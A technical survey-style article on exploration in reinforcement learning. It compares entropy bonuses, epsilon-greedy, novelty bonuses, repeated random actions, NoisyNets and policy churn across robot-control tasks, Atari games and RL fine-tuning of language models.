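| Version of soft actor-critic | Car | Drone | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Automatic τ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
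| Switching between critics | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Switching gave the best average on both tasks where soft actor-critic had struggled, although the runs on the car task varied so much that the gain there is uncertain. Automatic tuning, which applies one τ to every state, helped with the car but not the drone. It still didn't beat PPO on the tasks that need precision.

The agent keeps the entropy term in its policy update even after switching critics. In those states it therefore uses an entropy cost without an entropy reward, as Yu and colleagues recommend for all states. The two papers addressed different failures, a robot that didn't finish its task and a drone that couldn't fly precisely, and this fix worked for both.

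### How much these comparisons can settle

In the Hopper scores in the last table, changing only how soft actor-critic sets τ lowered its average by 26%, which is more than many of the differences between algorithms that such papers report. A claim that entropy helps or hurts therefore has to specify the weight, and a fair comparison has to tune both sides with equal effort. Andrychowicz and colleagues came closest to this by searching hundreds of configurations for each option, but they tried no fixed entropy weight above 0.003.

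The small number of seeds mainly makes modest effects hard to judge. Five runs are enough to establish that L2 regularization more than doubled PPO's score on Humanoid, but too few to tell whether the 9% gain from the entropy bonus on the same task was real. Likewise, a null result rules out a large benefit on the tasks tested but not a gain of a few per cent.

The choice of tasks is the main limit on what these experiments show about exploration. Every main comparison of running robots includes Hopper, usually with Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. These tasks reward progress at every step, so they can show whether entropy makes learning faster or more stable, but they barely test whether it helps an agent explore. The robot-arm tasks test exploration better because they give no reward for partial progress, and the entropy reward made results worse on them. None of these experiments compared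 an entropy bonus with directed exploration.

### Entropy in current control algorithms

Engineers still use the entropy reward. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) adapts soft actor-critic to train legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. It keeps the entropy reward and reports that automatic tuning of τ improved both stability and final performance. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) also uses soft actor-critic, to train an underwater vehicle to follow pipelines. It keeps τ at or above 0.018 so that the entropy reward never disappears.

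*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the entropy bonus critical because only a small set of joint positions counts as success, and the agent has to keep exploring near the goal to find it. That is a plausible reason to want randomness early in training. But a small target also demands precision, and Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy reward can mislead the agent when precision matters, so it would be worth testing the same arm with only an entropy cost.

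Zhang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most recent work on learned robot control still combined imitation of demonstrations with fine-tuning by methods such as PPO, even though soft actor-critic does well on standard benchmarks. They list computing requirements, sensitivity to settings and ease of customisation as the usual reasons. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) write in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* that the benefits of direct entropy bonuses in MuJoCo depend on the task, citing the 250,000-agent study and Choe and Kim.

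## In Atari games, is epsilon-greedy worse than directed exploration, or needed at all?

Atari games test exploration better than robot running tasks do because the games vary widely in how often they give rewards. In Pong, an agent that plays at random occasionally scores a point. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to fetch a key before the score changes. Researchers often treat seven games with sparse rewards as the hard ones to explore: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Gravitar, Venture, Solaris and Freeway.

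Early results favoured directed exploration. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), DQN with a novelty bonus learned significantly faster than DQN with ε-greedy alone on 14 games chosen for their difficulty. Later papers reported higher and higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but their agents often also had better learning algorithms and more data, so nobody could tell how much of the progress came from exploration. One well-known method, for example, trained on 1.97 billion frames, about 20 times as many as an earlier rival.

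### Adding a novelty bonus to the same agent

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several novelty bonuses to one agent and kept everything else the same. The agent was Rainbow, an improved DQN that replays surprising experiences more often and predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average. Each run lasted 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, and they averaged five runs per method. The full version of this workshop paper, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), extended the comparison to 60 games.

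Two of the bonuses are pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen a screen even if no two screens are identical. A model assigns the current screen a probability ρ, then trains on that screen once more and assigns it a new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count and the bonus are

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}.$$

If the probability rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1 and the bonus is 1. If it rises only from 1% to 1.01%, the model must have been trained on many similar screens, so the pseudo-count is 99 and the bonus is about 0.1. One version uses CTS as its model, and the other uses PixelCNN.

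The other two bonuses are prediction errors. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar screens, so the agent gets a larger bonus there. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards the agent when it fails to predict the result of its own action.

All four bonus agents also used ε-greedy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The study therefore tests whether adding a bonus improves on ε-greedy alone, not whether a bonus can replace it. NoisyNets, a fifth method, was the only one that explored without ε-greedy.

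The table shows each method's score on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames and the number of games, out of 60, in which its average score was higher or lower than that of ε-greedy alone. The counts include games where the difference was too small to matter.

| Exploration method | Montezuma's Revenge | Games above ε-greedy | Games below ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy alone | 780 | – | – |
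| ε-greedy and RND | 5,199 | 25 | 34 |
| ε-greedy and CTS pseudo-counts | 5,028 | 18 | 41 |
| ε-greedy and PixelCNN pseudo-counts | 4,652 | 24 | 33 |
| ε-greedy and ICM | 2,796 | 22 | 36 |
| NoisyNets | 2,435 | 44 | 16 |

The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but across the other games they lowered the score more often than they raised it. In Chopper Command, RND cut the score from 12,578 to 2,675. In Elevator Action, the agent with CTS pseudo-counts scored 0, compared with 75,946 for ε-greedy alone. A bonus changes what the agent maximises, so an agent can become good at finding new screens and still play the game badly.

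In the other six hard games, the bonuses had little advantage over ε-greedy. In Gravitar, ε-greedy scored 1,999 points and the best bonus scored 1,442. In Private Eye, Venture and Solaris, the best bonus did about as well as ε-greedy. The remaining two games don't show which method is better, because every agent scored about 34 in Freeway and none scored above zero in Pitfall!. A tie with ε-greedy can therefore mean that both methods explored well enough or that both failed.

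Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which might favour too much exploration elsewhere, so they retuned two of them on five easier games. These still had limited value outside a few games. Training for a billion frames didn't help much either. Scores kept rising in the easy games but mostly levelled off in the hard ones, and only RND gained from the extra data on Montezuma's Revenge.

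(The abstract of the workshop paper may seem to contradict the table, since it reports no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge from recent bonuses. The comparison there is with older bonuses, not with ε-greedy.)

Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay makes an exploration bonus less necessary. If the agent finds a rare reward once, it can replay that moment many times without having to reach it again. This would also explain why some of the hard games no longer look so hard. They were called hard because DQN with ε-greedy did badly on them, and part of the reason may have been DQN's learning rather than its exploration.

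A bonus's success can also depend on how the agent learns from it. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three methods on the deep-sea grid. RND and another method, ACB, failed when the agent learned the values of a policy that ignored the bonus, but they beat the paper's own method when the policy took the bonus into account. The paper's method did better when the policy ignored the bonus. Testing every bonus with the same agent is fair in that the agent doesn't vary, but that agent may suit some bonuses better than others.

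### Agents that beat human scores on the hard games

The strongest counterevidence to this study comes from agents that used directed exploration with far more data. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a two-part bonus to R2D2, a relative of DQN that has a memory and learns from many copies of the game running in parallel.

The first part measures novelty within an episode. The agent stores a summary of every state it visits and receives a bonus of roughly 1/√n, where n is the estimated number of similar states already stored. The summaries are designed to keep only what the agent can influence, so that a flickering background doesn't count as new. The agent clears the store when the episode ends, so it still has a reason to return to distant rooms it visited in earlier episodes. The second part uses RND to multiply the bonus by up to 5 in states that are unfamiliar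 over all of training.

A single network learns 32 policies, with weights on the bonus ranging from 0 to 0.3. The reported scores come from the policy with a weight of 0. The agent can therefore learn from its exploration without seeking novelty when it plays for points.

Badia and colleagues trained this agent and two versions of R2D2 for 35 billion frames each, 175 times as many as in the Rainbow comparison, with three runs per method.

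| Game | Human | R2D2 | R2D2 with RND | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,800 | 2,300 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | 6,500 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,600 | 32,500 | 19,500 | 100,000 |
| Gravitar | 3,400 | 13,300 | 15,600 | 14,100 |
| Venture | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| Solaris | 12,300 | 6,000 | 4,300 | 4,900 |

In the first three games, Never Give Up did far better than R2D2 with the same amount of data, so more data can't explain the gain. Pitfall! is the clearest case, because the agent crossed 14 rooms before its first reward, and dithering fails over such long stretches without reward. RND alone wasn't enough there, so the gain probably came from rewarding novelty within episodes.

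In the last three games, R2D2 did about as well or better without any bonus. (According to the abstract, the method doubles the base agent's performance in all the hard games, but in the table it does so in only three.) Never Give Up also did worse in some easy games. It scored 68,700 in Beam Rider, for example, compared with 111,100 for R2D2. Overall, it beat the human score in 51 of 57 games, one fewer than R2D2.

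Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human score in all 57. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made four main changes to Never Give Up, and only some of them concern exploration:

- Two separate networks estimate the values of game rewards and novelty bonuses.
- A bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies for each episode, favouring those that have recently scored well.
- The discount factor γ can be as high as 0.9999, so rewards thousands of steps away still count.
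- The agent's memory trains on stretches of play twice as long.

They also tested some of these changes without a novelty bonus. Adding a bandit that chose only the discount factor raised the number of games in which R2D2 beat the human score from 52 to 54. Its median score was then 2,358% of the human level, compared with 1,933% for Agent57. Directed exploration therefore helped Agent57 in its worst games, but scores in the typical game were higher without it.

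Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 beat the human score, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. The game is hard less because of exploration than because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, so the agent has to connect an early mistake with a much later loss. R2D2 also beat the human score in Skiing without a novelty bonus when γ was 0.9999.

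Agent57 also kept ε-greedy. Each copy of the agent took random actions at its own rate, and the bandit picked a policy at random half the time. Results on the hard games show that adding directed exploration to ε-greedy can be valuable, but no agent in these comparisons relied on a novelty bonus alone.

A later agent, MEME, needed much less data than Agent57. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), MEME scored 41,049 in Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored 3,094 after a billion. Rainbow, which used ε-greedy, scored slightly more than Agent57, reaching 3,461 after 200 million frames. The set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap shows that an agent's early progress depends heavily on things other than its exploration method.

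### Repeating a random action

A much simpler fix is to make random actions last longer, so that the next greedy step is less likely to undo them. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, proposed that the agent should pick a random action with probability ε, as usual, but then repeat it for a random number of steps n. They drew n from a heavy-tailed distribution,

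$$P(n) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

which makes most repeats short but allows a few very long ones. About 61% of random actions last a single step, 6% last at least ten steps and 0.6% last at least 100.

Suppose a robot with four moves has to go 20 steps to the right in an open field, and its greedy action is always something else. With ε = 0.1, ordinary ε-greedy makes 20 random moves to the right in a row with probability 0.025^20, or about 10^−32. With repeats, the robot starts a rightward run of at least 20 steps with probability

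$$0.1 \times \tfrac14 \times 0.031 \approx 0.0008,$$

or about once in 1,300 steps.

Dabney and colleagues also tried other distributions of repeat lengths on a chain with larger rewards further along. When the repeats were too short, the agent almost never reached the larger rewards. When very long repeats were as likely as short ones, it did little but explore. The heavy-tailed distribution avoided both problems. It resembles a model of how some animals search for food, in which they pick a direction and follow it for a distance that varies widely.

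The method even works on deep sea, but only in a version where the same button always moves the boat right. For N = 20 and ε = 0.1, one long repeat would reach the chest about once in 640 episodes, while an ordinary ε-greedy agent that has learned to go left would reach it about once in 10^26. In other environments, repeating an action can waste time if the agent walks into a wall, or end the episode if there is danger nearby.

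In Atari games, holding the joystick in one direction usually has a consistent effect, so repeating actions ought to help. Dabney and colleagues tested this on 57 games, training Rainbow for 200 million frames and R2D2 for 30 billion. In the table, the median is a percentage of the human score. The shortfall is how far an agent falls below human level on average, so lower is better.

| Agent | Median score | Shortfall |
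|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 203% | 0.139 |
| Rainbow with ε-greedy | 226% | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with CTS pseudo-counts | 173% | 0.150 |
| Rainbow with repeated random actions | 230% | 0.130 |
| R2D2 | 1,644% | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with RND | 1,114% | 0.151 |
| R2D2 with bootstrapped DQN | 1,662% | 0.096 |
| R2D2 with repeated random actions | 1,777% | 0.077 |

Repeated actions gave the best median and the smallest shortfall for both agents, although the gains for Rainbow were small. The novelty bonuses often did better on the hard games, but they did so much worse on the other games that both agents had a lower median and a larger shortfall. This agrees with the Rainbow study of 60 games and extends the result to a stronger agent with 150 times as much data.

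The improvement also suggests that part of ε-greedy's problem in these games is a lack of persistence. Repeating random actions is still dithering, because it uses no estimate of what the agent doesn't know. It adds only persistence, yet it reduced R2D2's shortfall by a quarter.

### Noise in the network's weights

NoisyNets also make exploration more consistent, by adding noise to the network instead of to its actions. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights W and adds a bias b. A noisy layer computes

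$$y = (W + W_{\text{noise}}\odot\xi_W)\,x + (b + b_{\text{noise}}\odot\xi_b),$$

where ξ stands for random numbers and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training adjusts W_noise and b_noise along with the other weights, so the network learns how much noise to use. The agent then takes the action with the highest noisy value. Because one draw of the noise changes the values of many states together, the agent's choices can vary in a more coordinated way than if it drew each random action separately.

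According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the original NoisyNets experiments got substantially higher Atari scores by replacing the entropy bonus in A3C and ε-greedy in DQN with NoisyNets. In the 60-game comparison, NoisyNets beat ε-greedy in 44 games, far more than any novelty bonus did. The NoisyNets agent didn't use ε-greedy, so random actions can't be essential to good results in most of these games.

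It is less clear that better exploration caused the gains. Noisy weights also change how a network learns, and the training loss does not directly measure how little the agent knows about a state. The advantage may not be reliable either. The plain Rainbow agent in the last table presumably used NoisyNets, since they are part of the original Rainbow, yet its median was lower than the ε-greedy version's.

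### Policy churn

If an agent can do without ε-greedy, something else must be making it try new actions. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found a source that most researchers had overlooked, which is that learning itself keeps changing the greedy action. A single learning update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states for Double DQN (a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values) and 6% for R2D2.

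They call this rapid change policy churn. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. They asked over 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the correct answer was about one.

Churn happens because a neural network shares its weights between states. When an agent with a table updates one entry, the others stay the same. When a network corrects its estimate for state s and action a, the estimate for another pair, $\bar s$ and $\bar a$, changes by approximately

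$$\eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a),$$

as Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, show. Here η is the step size, δ is the error that the update is correcting, and the product of gradients measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. If two actions have nearly equal values, a small change of this kind can reverse their order.

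Schaul and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Churn remained high when they froze the data distribution and when the network learned from actual returns instead of its own estimates, but fell sharply when they trained only a linear layer. They concluded that churn probably comes from combining noisy updates with a deep network, in which each update can affect every state.

### Does churn do the exploring?

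To test whether churn helps exploration, Schaul and colleagues compared four versions of Double DQN. They set ε to either 0.01 or 0, and had the agent act with either its latest network or its target network. The target network is an older copy that DQN normally uses only to compute learning targets. Double DQN refreshes it every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates, so an agent that acts with it keeps the same greedy policy for about half an hour of play.

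| | Latest network (churn) | Target network (little churn) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | Normal performance | Sometimes worse |
| ε = 0 | Still good in many games | Collapse in most games |

The collapse in the last cell is the most important result. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent with a fixed greedy policy and no random actions sees almost the same episode repeatedly. Either churn or a 1% rate of random actions was often enough to prevent this. An older network also delays the use of new knowledge by 120,000 frames, but that is far too short to explain a collapse.

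The test used only three runs per version, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a small difference between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0. A more important limit is that every version kept the usual decline in ε during the first 2% of training, about three million frames, which includes the period when the agent acts almost entirely at random. The test therefore shows that many agents can do without random actions after this initial phase, but not that they can do without them from the start.

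Churn may explore better than ε-greedy in some ways. It mostly swaps actions with similar values, so it is less likely to pick one that the agent already estimates to be disastrous. It can also change the agent's behaviour in many related states at once, which Schaul and colleagues compare to Thompson sampling.

However, churn is only partly like Thompson sampling, which becomes less random as the agent learns. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped improving. Double DQN also updates its network every 16 frames, or four decisions, so unlike bootstrapped DQN, it doesn't follow one value function for a whole episode. Churn varies the agent's behaviour regardless of what the agent still has to learn, so there is no reason to expect it to solve a problem like Pitfall!.

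### The harm that churn can do

The same changes that vary an agent's behaviour can damage what it has learned. Tang and Berseth argue that errors build up in a cycle, in which an update to the value estimates changes the policy in states outside the training batch, and these changes distort the next update. Their remedy, CHAIN, penalises the network for changing its outputs on one batch of states while it learns from another. This reduced the unintended changes and improved learning in small Atari-like games and simulated robot control. It also helped larger networks.

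This doesn't necessarily conflict with churn being useful for exploration. When Schaul and colleagues gave the agent a separate network for acting and refreshed it only about once per 1,000 updates, the agent kept most of the benefit. An agent could therefore lose much of the churn that DQN produces without exploring noticeably less. MEME reduces churn's effect on behaviour by training a separate policy to imitate the ε-greedy one, which smooths out sudden changes.

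Churn can even prevent exploration. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), PPO learned to cross a grid of four rooms, but its performance collapsed after about 80 rounds of training. Its value estimates were wrong in parts of the grid that it rarely visited, and early policy updates based on these errors steered it away from those parts, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the estimates. When the agent instead waited for its estimates to settle before each policy update, it avoided this problem and found the best policy.

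### Learning with no random actions at all

Some agents learn with ε = 0 from the first step. In *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL*, Dauparas, Tomioka and Hofmann (2018) trained Double DQN this way on three small control tasks. One was mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to get out. On this task, the greedy agent learned as well as agents whose ε fell from 1 to 0 over 25,000 or 100,000 steps, and perhaps slightly better. The results were similar when the agent had to balance a pole or swing up a two-link arm.

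On mountain car, a linear network never reached the goal, while a network with one hidden layer solved the task. Dauparas and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from accidental optimism. Every step in mountain car gives a negative reward, so a network whose estimates start near zero overrates any action it hasn't tried. A network with a hidden layer can lower its estimates for the bottom of the valley and keep them high for the slopes. A linear network tends to lower them everywhere, so the agent has less reason to explore the slopes.

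This can't be the whole explanation, because the greedy agent also learned the pole task, where rewards are positive and estimates near zero are therefore pessimistic. But the agent earns a reward at every step of that task, so it may not need to explore much.

*NFQ2.0* (2025) returned to the pole-balancing task with an updated version of an early neural Q-learning method. With ε = 0, the agent learned at least as fast as with the default setting, and it produced the steadiest policies late in training. The paper limits this finding to cases with reward shaping.

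The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches DQN with an ε that often starts high and then falls. This remains sensible advice for Atari games, because the churn experiments kept the early high-ε phase, and the agents that learned without it did so on much smaller problems.

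## Do entropy bonuses help when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a program can check. The model is the policy, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The vocabulary often has over 100,000 tokens. An answer can be thousands of tokens long, and the reward usually depends only on the final result, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

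In theory, this is a far harder exploration problem than deep sea. Pretraining makes it feasible because the model has already learned from ordinary text to give nearly all its probability to a few sensible tokens at each step. It therefore solves some of the problems some of the time before reinforcement learning begins.

Most of the experiments use PPO or a variant called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and every token in a wrong answer gets about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero. These experiments apply the entropy bonus in the form of an entropy cost.

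### Entropy collapse

Without an entropy bonus, a language model's outputs soon lose their randomness, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while the score rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps produced 76% of the improvement and removed 73% of the entropy.

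The two curves are so closely linked that a formula with two fitted constants, a and b, gives the score R from the entropy:

$$R = b - a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}.$$

The score reaches its ceiling, b − a, when the entropy reaches zero. For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 steps and predicted the score 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three learning algorithms produced the same curve.

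They conclude that a model gains reward by losing entropy until it has none left, though they point out that studies with other models or data have seen different patterns. The fit alone can't establish this conclusion, because two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will usually lie on a smooth curve, whether or not one limits the other. A better test is to keep the entropy up and see whether the reward rises further.

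Their explanation of why entropy falls is more convincing. For a softmax policy that takes a small gradient step of size η, the entropy in state s changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi(a|s),\;\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)\bigr),$$

where A(s, a) is the advantage. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and only one of them leads to a correct answer. If it is the likelier one, the entropy falls by 0.071η. If it is the other one, the entropy rises by the same amount. A pretrained model's favourite tokens are usually good, so the first case is more common and entropy falls on average. The effect is strongest on easy questions, and it comes from very few tokens. At the first training step of one model, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

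The formula assumes that each token in each state has its own logit, as in a table. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a version for neural networks, in which the change in entropy again depends on how probability and advantage are related. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also drops the assumption, aiming to control entropy at every step.

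Falling entropy is therefore partly a sign of success, since a model that is right more often usually concentrates its probability on fewer choices. It becomes harmful when the model stops producing correct but less likely solutions. Training then raises pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

Learning also slows as entropy falls. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that the length of the gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over the whole answer. If that entropy is 0.01, the gradient is at most 0.02, and the model almost stops learning whether its answers are good or bad, as on the plateau in the two-action example. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a more severe entropy collapse goes with a worse match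 between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

### Tests of the usual bonus

Cui and colleagues tested an entropy bonus at four weights, τ. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus hardly changed the entropy, and at 0.01 the entropy grew out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept the entropy steady, but the score was no better than without a bonus. They also tried a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which kept the entropy steady but lowered the score.

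A weight that works on one dataset may fail on another. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, describe how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model. In a trial on a model with 3 billion parameters, the entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only mathematics. When they added programming problems and kept the same weight, the entropy exploded. They gave up the bonus and loosened PPO's clipping instead. (They also found that a line in the model's instructions, "Be as casual and as long as you want", raised the entropy and improved exploration.)

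Shen's results are slightly more favorable to the bonus. He trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Adding the usual bonus to GRPO raised the average score from 45.0% to 45.2% for one model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for the other. It also reduced the computing time needed to match GRPO's best score, from 57 GPU-hours to 49 for the first model and from 237 to 215 for the second.

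These small gains for language models are less unusual than Shen suggests. He contrasts them with the large benefits he sees in robotics and games, but PPO also gained little from the bonus in the big robot comparisons.

### A vast vocabulary and long answers

Two features of language models make the bonus riskier. The first is the number of actions. With an entropy cost, the best policy at each step is again a Boltzmann policy with temperature τ. Suppose that τ is 0.001, one token is right, and every other token lowers the chance of a correct final answer by one percentage point. Each wrong token then gets e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, of the right token's probability. If there were only 18 actions, as on an Atari joystick, the 17 wrong ones would together get 0.08% of the total probability, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the wrong ones together get 87%.

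If each wrong token lowers the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points instead of one, wrong tokens' total share drops to 0.03%. The same weight can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on small differences in how much a mistake matters, which may be why one weight had opposite effects on Mistral's two datasets. The damage can also compound, because as the model makes more mistakes, its chance of a correct answer falls, and each further mistake then lowers that chance by less, which leaves less to oppose the bonus.

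The second feature is length. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, point out that if every token has a probability ε of ruining the answer, an answer of T tokens survives with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With ε = 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-token answers remain intact, compared with under 2% of 4,000-token answers. This calculation assumes that every mistake is final. Reasoning models often check and correct their work, so the real losses should be smaller.

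Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on answer length. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. With short limits (512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown), entropy bonuses with weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved the score. On MATH, every weight tested made the score worse once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, even the smallest weight no longer helped at 512 tokens.

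The largest weight, 0.01, lowered scores by far the most. On Countdown, it reduced the score by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit and by 64 points, to about zero, with a 512-token limit. A weight of 0.001 reduced scores by only 0.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on Countdown at the longest limits, and a model with 7 billion parameters gained 0.1 and 0.2 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a mild bonus stops helping when answers are long, but not that it does much harm.

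Shen tested the effect of the vocabulary separately, in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. He also proves an upper limit on how much the bonus can reduce the reward. When only one answer is correct, the limit's main term is τH ln A, where H is the longest permitted answer and A is the size of the vocabulary. With his settings of τ = 0.002 and H = 3,072, this term is about 73. The reward for a correct answer is only 1, so the limit is too loose to show how large the problem is in practice.

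### A change of temperature

Working out the best policy exactly also shows what the bonus can't do. Many training recipes keep the model close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Treat a whole answer y as one action with reward r(y), and let β be the weight on the KL penalty. The objective with an entropy bonus is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;-\; \tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

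The two terms that contain log π(y) combine into one with weight β + τ. What remains is an ordinary entropy-regularised problem in which answer y is worth r(y) + β log π_ref(y). Its solution is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta+\tau}\right) \;=\; \Bigl[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\Bigr]^{\beta/(\beta+\tau)}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the solution without a bonus, which Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) give in *SAGE*. The bonus only raises it to a power below 1, which is the same as sampling whole answers from that solution at a temperature of (β + τ)/β instead of 1. This shifts probability from likely answers to unlikely ones without changing their ranking.

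For example, suppose the reference model gives a standard correct solution a probability of 10%, and gives an unusual correct solution and a particular wrong answer 0.01% each. Let β = 0.1. Without a bonus, the trained model is 1,000 times as likely to give the standard solution as the unusual one, and 22 million times as likely to give it as the wrong answer. A bonus with τ = 0.1 cuts these ratios to 32 and 4,700. Relative to the standard solution, the unusual one is now 32 times as likely as it was without the bonus, and the wrong answer is 4,700 times as likely.

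Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty, and three of the teams above did so. With β = 0, the reference model vanishes from the formula, and π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/τ). At τ = 0.001, each correct answer then gets about 10^434 times the probability of each wrong one. But a vocabulary of 150,000 allows about 10^5176 different strings of 1,000 tokens. Even if ten tokens would do equally well at every step, the correct strings would be so rare that the best policy would almost always write gibberish. Training avoids this only because it starts from the pretrained model and stops long before it reaches the optimum. (This calculation counts the entropy of the whole answer, as an entropy reward would. An entropy cost ignores later entropy, so its pull towards gibberish is weaker.)

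The solution without a bonus has a weakness of its own, which is that it multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor. A correct solution that the reference model almost never writes stays too rare for training to find. Lee and colleagues respond by multiplying the reference policy by a guide function q(y), which can be different for every answer:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\; q(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

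Unlike the entropy bonus, this can change the order of the answers. It is hard to choose q without knowing which rare answers are correct. One version of the method favours places where the model is uncertain about the next token, since a solution can often branch there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this guide is imperfect, because entropy also rises when the model is only restating the problem. They report higher pass@1 and pass@256 on mathematics problems.

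### Looser clipping

The most widely used alternative to the bonus is to change PPO's clipping threshold. With the usual value of 0.2, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by 20% in one round of updates. This hardly affects a token with a probability of 90%, which can't grow by 20%, but a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. An algorithm called DAPO raises the upper threshold to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change known as clip-higher. If the 1% token grew by the maximum in each of ten rounds, it would reach about 12% instead of 6%.

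Unlike an entropy bonus, raising the upper threshold benefits only tokens from successful answers, so a useless token that the model never writes gets no boost. Rastogi and colleagues kept the upper threshold between 0.26 and 0.28 while training their main model, adjusting it by hand to hold the entropy steady. In their small trials, a higher threshold kept entropy up on the mathematics data but let it fall on the mixed data, where the entropy bonus had made it explode.

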